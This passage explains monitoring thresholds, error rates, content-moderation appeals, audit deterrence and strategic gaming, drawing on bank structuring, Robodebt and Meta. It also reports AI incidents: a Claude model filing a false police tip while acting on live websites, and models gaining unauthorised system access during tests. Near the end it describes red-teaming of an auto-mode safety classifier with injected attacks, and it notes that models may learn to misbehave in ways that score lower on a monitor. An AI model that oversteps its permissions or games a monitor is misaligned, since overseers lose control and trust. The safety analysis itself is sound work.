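OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists a much larger number of child safety reports, with 126,597 sent to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. That figure has no error rate either, but the reported material is often the violation itself, so whoever receives a report can check it. A referral about violence is a prediction, and a police visit can change the outcome. If no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plan.

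OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including particular figures. The most useful figures would be the number of cases reviewers considered, what the police concluded about each referral, and how many people who later committed violence had been flagged but not referred. The last figure would give a rough idea of recall, though only for attackers whose accounts OpenAI can identify.

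### Stopping a whole activity

Sometimes the evidence counts against a whole activity. In October 2026, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, the tests in which it studies its own models (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude had taken several kinds of unintended action on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal.

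In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and claimed to have seen someone matching a description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives.

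According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and reported it to the police nine days after that, on October 7. The police department called the delay unacceptable.

The delay helps to explain why Anthropic stopped the whole activity. A company can end one bad run only if it notices the problem while the run is in progress. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A company that samples 10% of its transcripts has a 90% chance of never looking at a one-off incident. Stopping internal tests is also less disruptive than stopping a public service, because no customer loses access.

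A deliberate search can miss incidents. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This two-stage search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

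Anthropic had already halted other activities that summer, and it restarted them in stages. It paused security tests of unreleased models until it had built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier environments in which its models learn by trial and error.

The safety of a restart depends on the review that permits it. During an earlier freeze in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults and reinstated them only after repairs. But it found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in use for longer. At the end of August, some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or an updated classifier.

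## Content moderation, appeals and people wrongly flagged

Most large social media platforms sort posts into three bands by suspicion score. Software removes the highest-scoring posts, reviewers examine the middle band, and the rest stay up unless a user reports them.

### How platforms set the bands

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes its review process in *How We Review Content* (2020). Its systems may remove posts that they rate as nearly certain to break the rules, and they send less certain cases to reviewers. Meta ranks those cases by how much harm the content could do, how quickly people are sharing it and how likely it is to break the rules.

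A post's expected audience matters when ranking posts for review, just as the size of the possible loss matters when an operator ranks audits. A post with a 30% chance of breaking the rules and 100,000 expected viewers should be reviewed before an equally severe one with a 90% chance and 100 expected viewers.

The score threshold for automatic removal depends on how many wrongful removals the platform will accept. Staff can check this threshold by labeling a sample of posts that score just above it, where precision is usually lower than for automatic removals as a whole. The lower threshold, above which posts go to human reviewers, depends mostly on how many posts the reviewers can handle.

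Meta measures wrongful removals and missed content separately. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates the precision of removals by having staff label samples of removed content. Sometimes two people judge each item and a third settles disagreements. The staff apply the same policies as the original reviewers, so they may repeat some of the same mistakes.

For content that stays up, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. Its *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) describes sampling views instead of posts, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. Prevalence includes views of harmful posts that nobody detected, that are still waiting for review or that a reviewer wrongly cleared. It doesn't count the views that removals prevented, so it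 is not a miss rate. Estimating it also takes a lot of labelling, because at a prevalence of 0.07%, a simple random sample would need about 140,000 views to contain 100 harmful ones.

Meta has another queue for catching its own false positives. According to CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, Meta ranks posts in this queue by the sensitivity of the topic, the probability that the flag is wrong, the predicted number of views and who posted them. Reviewers check these posts only if they have time. The ranking is a sensible way to use limited time, but it means a wrongly flagged person with few followers is among the least likely to have their post reviewed again.

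### Meta's higher thresholds

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would proactively look only for illegal content and severe violations, and would mostly wait for user reports on the rest. It also decided to require more confidence before removing anything. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how it raised the thresholds of its automated systems, sometimes required several layers of review, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten removals were wrong.

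Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. Neither figure measures how many correct removals Meta also stopped making. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts a day, 150 of them wrongly, and then halves its mistakes to 75. If it now removes 900 posts a day, it leaves up 25 harmful posts that it would have removed before. If it now removes 500, it leaves up 425 such posts, and its precision is still 85%. Meta did say that it acted on less content in a range of policy areas.

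Meta's later figures on precision are more useful. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a global precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. These are probably better than the 80% to 90% implied by the December 2024 estimate, though the two may not cover the same removals. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. Out of hundreds of billions of posts, that could still be more than 100 million mistakes.

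The figures for harmful content are harder to interpret. Most categories changed little, but the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled:

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mostly new training and procedures for the people who label samples |
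| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta therefore accepts that the new policy caused part of the first, small rise. The largest rise came when Meta changed how reviewers label the samples, so nobody outside the company can tell how much more violent content people saw. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that Meta would begin using AI to help measure prevalence, which makes comparisons with earlier years even harder.

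Supporters of Meta's change argue that automated removal was silencing too many people. The digital-rights group EFF welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many kinds of mistakes, and cited reports that Meta had heavily suppressed LGBTQ+ content. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued that human review is critical because automated systems will always produce false positives.

Critics object that waiting for user reports leaves harmful posts up. SMEX, a digital-rights group based in Lebanon, considers user reports less reliable than automated enforcement because they depend on who sees a post and whether that person reports it. Members of a private group who welcome threats will rarely report them. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group,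 on a surge of threats and hate speech against elected officials in the United States after the change. Political tension may also have risen over the same period, so the timing alone can't show how much of the surge the policy caused.

The argument is partly about values, since the two sides would weigh a wrongful removal and a missed threat differently. But Meta could settle some of it by publishing recall at the old and new thresholds for each type of harm, because a higher threshold may be justified for mild insults even if it isn't for threats.

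### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish figures on their moderation, including, according to the European Commission, the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. When platforms restrict content, they must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database. Users can then complain to the platform free of charge and, if that fails, take the dispute to an independent body.

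Platforms now use a common template for these reports, which makes them easier to compare, but they still measure their own performance. *Trading nuance for scale* recounts how researchers found that the platform X claimed in its statements of reasons to moderate entirely by hand, while acknowledging automated tools in its transparency reports. The errors platforms report are also mostly errors in applying their own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms based 99% of their decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms and conditions, not on reports of illegal content.

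In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of the platforms' own filings, finds that the rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when platforms reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39%) of the 45.3 million complaints for which they published an outcome. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube.

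Very few users go further. Independent bodies decided 7,770 disputes in those six months, and 85.5% of the decisions went against the platform. Some of those losses are weak evidence that the original decision was wrong. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that the Appeals Centre, one of these bodies, ruled for the user when a platform failed to send it the disputed content.

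### Why the reversal rate is not the false positive rate

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate", but TikTok's own figures show why that is misleading. Global Dating Insights, a trade outlet, reports that TikTok's software handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions. An error rate of 2.4% across those decisions is compatible with a reversal rate of 46.2% on appeal.

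Suppose users publish a billion posts and software removes a million of them, 24,000 wrongly. Half of the wrongly flagged users appeal, which makes 12,000 appeals. Only 1.4% of the rightly flagged users appeal, but there are so many of them that they add another 14,000. If the platform judges every appeal correctly, the results are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 12,000 of 26,000 appeals | 46% |
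| Share of removals that are wrong | 24,000 of 1,000,000 removals | 2.4% |
| False positive rate | 24,000 of nearly a billion harmless posts | 0.0024% |

If only a tenth of the wrongly flagged users appealed, the reversal rate would drop to 15% even though the software made the same mistakes, so a platform could lower its reversal rate by making the appeal button hard to find.

Real reversal rates also depend on how the platform judges appeals. YouTube's low rate might mean that it removes content accurately, that it rarely admits mistakes or that it receives many complaints without merit. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months. The online retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of decisions, perhaps because sellers can get a listing back by supplying a missing document, in which case the original decision may have been right.

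Some appeals are about harmful content that a platform left up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists these disputes as well as those about removals and suspensions. To estimate the share of removals that are wrong, a platform has to label a random sample of all its removals, including those that nobody appealed.

### A better monitor or a moved threshold

A better monitor can reduce false positives without missing more harm, unlike a higher threshold. OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse, released in November 2026, appears to be an example. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones.

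If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, its precision was 10%. The new one would flag 520 images, including the same 100 abusive ones, so its precision would be 19% and false flags would fall from 900 to 420. Precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9, whatever the starting figure. The operating point moves straight to the left on the ROC plot. Raising the old tool's threshold until it flagged only 520 images would almost certainly have missed some of the abusive ones.

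Precision varies with who uses the classifier and at what threshold. At fal, one of the companies that tested it, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse images. At invideo AI, another of the companies, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that a new system for detecting sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Moving a threshold cannot produce both improvements at once. However, Meta describes these as early tests, and it chose which results to publish.

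OpenAI also changed what happens after a flag. A ChatGPT user who tries to find abusive material now gets a warning that explains the consequences and points to specialist help. OpenAI deletes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can bring longer suspensions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. A mistaken 24-hour suspension does little damage, so OpenAI can justify it on weaker evidence than the later steps require.

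### When a mismatch became an accusation

Government agencies have made worse mistakes than any of these by treating flags as proof. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' and sent a questionnaire to claimants whose records didn't match. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. Those who didn't reply within ten days could be found to have committed fraud and charged a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. The state could then take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

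The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. About 44,000 were wrong. The error rate was 85% for the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44% for the 22,589 in which staff had played some part.

The process failed at the audit step. A flag that is right 15% of the time justifies having someone examine a file, but nobody did so in most of these cases. The error rate was lower when staff were involved, although the two groups of cases may have differed. A process that wrongly accuses people 44% of the time is still indefensible. The software also could not distinguish a lie from a misunderstanding or an employer's error.

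Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax office's records gave income for the year. The government divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits, would seem to have hidden A$1,000 in each two-week period on benefits.

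The letters asked people to correct the record themselves, often with payslips from years earlier, and the government claimed a debt from those who couldn't. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year, and at its peak the scheme produced about that many a week. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

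The main failure here was that the government put the burden of proof on the accused person. An average can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so the government had no debt to enforce until it found better evidence. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because the largest mismatches often belonged to people whose income had changed the most during the year, whether or not they had reported it honestly.

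### Equal thresholds and unequal errors

Wrong flags often fall more heavily on some groups than others, as they did in US tax audits. This can happen even when a monitor's scores are calibrated for every group and the operator uses one threshold for everyone. Suppose a monitor gives accounts only two scores, 50% and 5%, and in every group those are the actual shares of accounts breaking the rules. If the operator flags every account that scores 50%, half of the flagged accounts in each group are innocent, and a group with a larger share of its accounts at 50% has a larger share of its innocent accounts flagged.

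| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Accounts that score 50% | 2,000 | 500 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | 1,000 | 250 |
| All harmless accounts | 8,600 | 9,275 |
| False positive rate | 11.6% | 2.7% |
| Recall | 71% | 34% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is more than four times as likely to get one. Rearranging the formula for precision shows why. With *b* as the base rate, *r* as recall and *v* as precision,

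false positive rate = *r* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect monitor can't have the same precision, recall and false positive rate for both. The operator could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for one group, but it would then treat two people with the same probability of harm differently, and it would need to know everyone's group. The apparent difference in base rates may also be an artefact if the records come from past enforcement that focused more on one group.

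A second cause is that the monitor works worse for some people. EFF blames many wrongful removals on Meta's failure to invest in the languages and cultures of its users. A monitor that misreads a dialect scores harmless posts too high. Better training data can reduce that error for one group without harming another.

Classifiers can also miss abuse of some groups of children more often than others. OpenAI published its abuse classifier's results by race, and Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that it caught only 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If real images resemble the test set, the classifier misses abuse of Black children at least two and a half times as often. Other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures,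 so their results may be better or worse.

### What notice, explanation and appeal can repair

Notice only works if it reaches the person. The Michigan questionnaires often didn't, yet the state treated the lack of a reply as evidence. An explanation also has to identify the fact in dispute. A user who is told "we read this sentence as a threat", rather than just "you broke our rules on violence", can reply that it was a song lyric. Similarly, a welfare recipient who learns that an agency averaged their income over a year can see the mistake at once.

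People must also be able to find and use the appeals process. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging moderation decisions doesn't comply with the Digital Services Act, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. An appeal is more likely to correct a mistake when someone new reviews the case with new evidence, since rerunning the same monitor on the same post will usually give the same result. Meta says people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

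Even a perfect appeal process helps only those who use it. In the example of a million removals, 12,000 wrongly flagged users never appealed, and their posts stayed down. People who don't speak the platform's language well, or who fear the agency accusing them, may be the most likely to be wrongly flagged and the least likely to appeal. Retraining a monitor only on successful appeals would therefore correct its mistakes about confident, persistent users first.

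Appeals also come too late to undo some losses. Restoring a post about Saturday's protest on Monday does little good, and a refund doesn't reverse an eviction. Where waiting does little harm, the operator can hold the penalty until the appeal is over. Michigan could have delayed its fines this way at almost no cost. A platform can't leave up a credible threat while its author appeals, so accuracy in the first decision matters much more there.

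## How people and AI systems adapt to thresholds

People who know where a threshold is can change their behaviour to fall just below it, and the recall that an operator measured beforehand then no longer holds. Cash deposits at American banks are a well-documented example, because the reporting threshold has been public for decades.

### Splitting deposits to stay under $10,000

US banks must file a report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million of these reports for that fiscal year.

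Some people split a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid the report, which is called structuring. Banks that suspect it file a separate suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) lists about 1.3 million such reports that cited structuring, out of 4.6 million in all, down from 1.5 million out of 4.3 million the year before (*Year in Review for FY 2022*, 2023). These figures show how often banks suspect structuring, not how often it happens. The fall could mean that fewer people split deposits or that banks reported it less often.

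Congress responded by making the adaptation itself a crime. In testimony to Congress, the Department of Justice (2018) explained that the structuring offences exist to stop people from evading the reports. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the main banking regulators, defines structuring as making cash transactions of any amount, at any number of banks and on any number of days, in order to evade the report. Someone who moves further below $10,000 to avoid the report is still committing the offence. The U.S. Code (*31 USC 5324*) sets a maximum of five years in prison, with higher penalties for aggravated cases.

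Banks have to look for patterns as well as large deposits. In one case FinCEN describes, a man opened accounts at several banks in the same county within two and a half weeks. His cash deposits, each between $9,000 and $9,900, totaled more than $540,000. Reaching that total takes at least 55 such deposits, which together look far more suspicious than one large deposit would have.

Two deposits are much weaker evidence of structuring. The examiners' manual from the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators, warns against inferring it when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday. A busy shop might take that much cash. The 2025 guidance confirms that deposits near $10,000 don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report. *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds that a senior Treasury official called the time and money spent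 on structuring reports about legitimate businesses inefficient and unnecessary.

The Treasury is considering higher reporting thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Higher thresholds would mean fewer reports, but people who want to avoid being reported could adjust to the new thresholds too.

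### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) modelled this behaviour as a game with two moves. The operator publishes a rule, and each person then changes what the rule measures only if the benefit of a better outcome exceeds the effort or expense of the change. The paper's opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books to help their child get in, even if nobody reads them.

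Suppose a monitor scores people from 0 to 100 and flags anyone at 70 or above. Without any attempt to lower their scores, all offenders would score at least 70 and all honest people would score below 70. Lowering a score costs $1 a point, and avoiding a flag is worth $10. An offender at 75 will pay just over $5 to get below 70, but an offender at 85 won't pay the more than $15 required. The monitor therefore misses every offender whose original score was between 70 and 80.

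The operator can get them back by moving the line to 60:

| Natural score | Line at 70 | Line at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 (honest) | Passes | Passes |
| 60 to 70 (honest) | Passes | Pays up to $10 to pass |
| 70 to 80 (offender) | Pays up to $10 to pass | Flagged |
| 80 and above (offender) | Flagged | Flagged |

With the line at 60, the monitor flags every offender and nobody else. But honest people with scores between 60 and 70 now have to avoid a flag at their own expense, perhaps by doing paperwork or giving up harmless activities that look suspicious. If 1,000 of them are spread evenly over that range, this costs them about $5,000 in total.

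The example works because the operator knows what each change costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to get close to the best accuracy for one broad family of costs, in which each state has its own cost regardless of how a person reached it. They also proved that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally best rule, one that no small change would improve, is almost certainly intractable too.

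Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the estimates of how much a spammer would lose by making each change were only roughly right. Removing a link to malware, for instance, defeats the purpose of the message. Signals like this are valuable to an operator because offenders can't change them without giving up what they wanted.

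### Who pays for a stricter line

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) use the term "social burden" for the money that honest people spend to pass. They define it as the average cost that a deserving person would have to pay to get the right decision. They proved that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, an operator who uses a stricter line to gain accuracy against gaming also increases this burden. They recommend considering lines between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate against it, which in the example means between 70 and 60.

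Raising a threshold to deter gaming can also burden some groups more than others. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. If a lender raises its threshold to protect itself from gaming, creditworthy Black applicants must therefore raise their scores by more, on average, than creditworthy white applicants, and this gap grows as the threshold rises. The researchers used real scores but assumed how hard it is to gain each point instead of measuring it.

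The same change may also cost some people more than others. Suppose in the example that group A pays $1 to lower its score by a point and group B pays $2, perhaps because its members have less time or can't afford advice. A line at 60 is right for group A, but members of group B can afford to move only five points, so the right line for them is 65. If both groups face a line at 62, offenders in group A who started with scores from 70 to 72 escape, and honest people in group B who started with scores from 67 to 70 get flagged.

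Hu, Immorlica and Wortman Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, proved that this pattern holds generally in their model. When one group finds it harder to game the rule and the operator must use the same rule for everyone, the operator's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects some of the disadvantaged one. Subsidising the disadvantaged group can leave both groups worse off, because the operator changes its rule in response.

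These models assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Most honest users of a chatbot or a bank don't know their suspicion score and wouldn't try to lower it, so a stricter threshold would flag more of them without changing their behavior. Milli and colleagues note that people learn to game a rule gradually, so an operator could start near the threshold it would use if nobody gamed the rule and tighten it over time.

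### Audits as a deterrent

An operator can leave the threshold where it is and make gaming it riskier. Economists study this choice as an inspection game or audit game, in which one side decides whom to check and the other decides whether to break the rules.

Suppose a violation gains someone $1,000 and brings a $20,000 penalty if an audit finds it. If the audit probability is *p*, the expected penalty is *p* × $20,000, which exceeds the gain when *p* is above 5%. If the violator must also return the $1,000, the required audit probability is slightly lower, at 1,000/21,000 or 4.8%. If reviewers recognise only half of the violations they examine, the required audit probability doubles to about 10%.

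A known cut-off is an inefficient way to use audits to deter violations. If the operator audits every case above the line and none below it, people above it face a 100% chance of an audit, 20 times what is needed to deter them. People below it have no chance of being audited, so even a million-dollar penalty wouldn't deter them. Suppose 10,000 people could commit the violation while staying below the line. Auditing slightly more than 500 of them at random would give all 10,000 an expected loss from the violation. Auditing 400 would deter none of them, if they all weigh the odds the same way.

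Deterrence gives an operator a second reason to run random audits, besides measuring what the monitor misses. But the 1,070 daily audits in the running example cover only about 0.1% of sessions. Spread evenly, they would deter a violation that gains someone $1,000 only if the penalty were close to $1 million.

An operator can do better by auditing scores just below the threshold more heavily than lower ones. Suppose an offender would naturally score 70, and each ten-point reduction makes the violation $200 less profitable. At a score of 60 the offender gains $800, and a 4% chance of an audit is enough to deter the violation. At 50 the required chance is 3%, and at 20 the offender gains nothing. The audit rate can therefore fall as the score falls. This doesn't work for violations that look normal from the start, because the offender gives up nothing to score 20.

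Moving the threshold at random has a similar effect. If the operator picks a new threshold between 60 and 80 at random each day, a case that scores 61 has a 5% chance of being flagged. The same penalty then deters nearly everyone above 61 instead of only those above 70. However, two people with identical scores may be treated differently on different days, which is hard to justify to the person who lost an account. Randomness is easier to defend if it decides only who gets audited.

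*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the earlier model of gaming. In its central example, a lender scores applicants on income, a credential and the assets they report. Misreporting assets costs an applicant 0.2 units, earning the credential honestly costs 0.6, and being caught misreporting costs a further 2. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected cost of misreporting is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 units, so the applicant cheats. With a 40% chance, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. A lender that can verify a claim may therefore be able to keep using it, even if it is easy to fake.

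The model also explains why some gaming may continue under the best policy. If the penalty would cost one person $20,000 and another only $4,000, a 5% chance of an audit deters the first, but deterring the second takes 25%. Checking everyone five times as often may cost more than the remaining violations do. Deterrence is also harder when people have several ways to cheat, because checking for one may lead them to switch to another.

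Heavier auditing also harms innocent people, since audits sometimes accuse them. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a company that doesn't bear this harm will prefer harsher penalties and fewer checks than a planner who counts it. These mathematical results are about simplified agents and don't show how real applicants would respond.

### When penalties don't deter

A $20,000 penalty deters only people who would have to pay it. Someone using an anonymous account may lose only the account. If replacing it costs $10 and a violation gains $1,000, even certain detection won't deter them if it comes after they have taken the money. If detection comes in time to stop the violation, the operator would still need to catch more than 99% of attempts to make trying unprofitable. A monitor has to prevent harm from such people directly, and banning them may only lead them to open another account, as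 the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

Operators can give people more to lose by verifying identities, taking a deposit or granting riskier permissions only to established accounts. The Treasury's interest in how long a bank has known a customer would fit this reasoning, since a long-standing customer is easier to identify and has more to lose. But verification shuts out honest people who lack documents, and a thief who takes over an old account benefits from its good record.

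Deterrence is even less dependable for AI models. Models don't pay fines, and it is unclear how much the prospect of shutdown or retraining would change their behaviour. Many harmful actions by AI agents are mistakes, such as treating a vague request as permission to delete something. A penalty can't deter an action that the agent doesn't recognise as a violation. Penalties may work better on the companies and people who deploy the agent.

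Models can adapt to a threshold without intending to evade it. If developers reward a model in training for avoiding flags, it may learn to behave better, or it may only learn to behave badly in ways that score lower. The flag rate falls in both cases. To tell them apart, developers need a check they did not use in training, such as a human audit of randomly chosen sessions.

### What each intervention reveals

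Someone who is blocked immediately after an action learns that it crossed the threshold. If a ban is delayed, they learn less, because they may have done hundreds of things since the action that triggered it. They learn nothing from a silent audit unless the operator acts on it. US law deliberately imposes silence by forbidding banks to tell customers about suspicious activity reports.

Interventions that reveal less to offenders tend to let harm continue longer. Suppose an account causes $50 of harm a day and the operator waits a week before banning it, allowing $350 of harm. If the offender would have learned enough from an instant ban to keep the next account running ten days longer, that ban would have led to $500 of extra harm, so the delay was worthwhile. If the next account would have lasted only three days longer, the delay was a mistake. At a constant rate of harm, waiting is justified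 only if it shortens the offender's later activity by more than the length of the wait. It is never justified for a single action that could be catastrophic.

An operator can block a dangerous action immediately and decide about the account later. Banning a group of accounts on the same day also makes it harder for any one person to work out which action led to their ban.

Explaining denials involves a similar trade-off. Auto mode gives a reason with each denial, which helps a coding agent find a safer method, but a hostile user would also learn more about the monitor from it. The limit on repeated denials restricts how much anyone can learn in one session.

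### Secrecy and the right to know the rules

Companies often keep their monitors secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is "not a robust solution" because details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. They add that transparency is highly desirable in matters of public interest and that regulation sometimes requires it. But they accept that some classifiers may work well only if they stay secret.

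Secrecy is unfair because the people who know how a hidden rule works tend to be those with the right contacts. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share information about gaming Amazon's book recommendations, which put authors outside those groups at a disadvantage. Secrecy also protects bad rules from criticism, such as the income averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

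People need to know what is forbidden, what evidence led to a decision against them and how to challenge it. They don't need to know the exact score that triggers a flag or which cases the operator will audit tomorrow. American banking law makes roughly this distinction. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions and the ban on structuring are public, but each bank sets the details of its own monitoring.

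Operators should also disclose that they run random audits, because an audit that nobody expects can't deter anyone. An operator could announce that it checks about 5% of a certain kind of case without saying how it chooses them. An operator that keeps its threshold secret should let independent testers measure its error rates, so that outsiders can verify that the threshold works.

### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

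Anthropic gave outside testers this kind of access before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks came from three datasets covering broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats.

Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, with recommendations for improving it. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested the new version on held-out attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

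Anthropic reports that on the held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Suppose the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks. The new one would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the 880 that the old version caught, leaving 78 misses, or 7.8%. That is close to the reported 7%, given the rounding. Some verdicts might have changed even without the improvements, since a language model can judge the same case differently on a second run. But random changes alone should produce about as many losses as gains, and here there were more than three times as many gains.

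The held-out set shows that Anthropic did more than teach the classifier to recognise the attacks it was given. The combined 7% miss rate is weaker evidence of this because it includes those attacks, and Anthropic didn't publish a separate rate for the held-out ones. Anthropic also cautions that 7% isn't the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

A held-out set also can't show how the classifier would do against someone who studies the new version and changes their approach. The held-out attacks came from the same testers as the shared ones, so they probably resembled the shared attacks more than a stranger's would. The set becomes less useful if Anthropic keeps adjusting the classifier after each result and retesting it on the same attacks, because this gradually fits the classifier to those attacks even if nobody reads them. The published results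 don't show whether the new version blocks more harmless actions, and blocking more actions overall is an easy way to reduce misses.

Another outside test used attacks that weren't adapted to the system being tested. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which outside content contained hostile instructions meant to hijack an agent. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without permission checks. The test could therefore show very little about how much protection auto mode added.

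Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of when a monitor should step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent makes it will stop a lot of work that would never have caused harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change leaves only a few chances to catch it. The timing affects both the false positive and false negative rates, so a tester who changes it has to measure them again.

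In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A miss rate measured on one model may therefore be too low for the next, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Apollo plans to repeat its tests when a developer releases a new version of a monitor or the monitored models become riskier.
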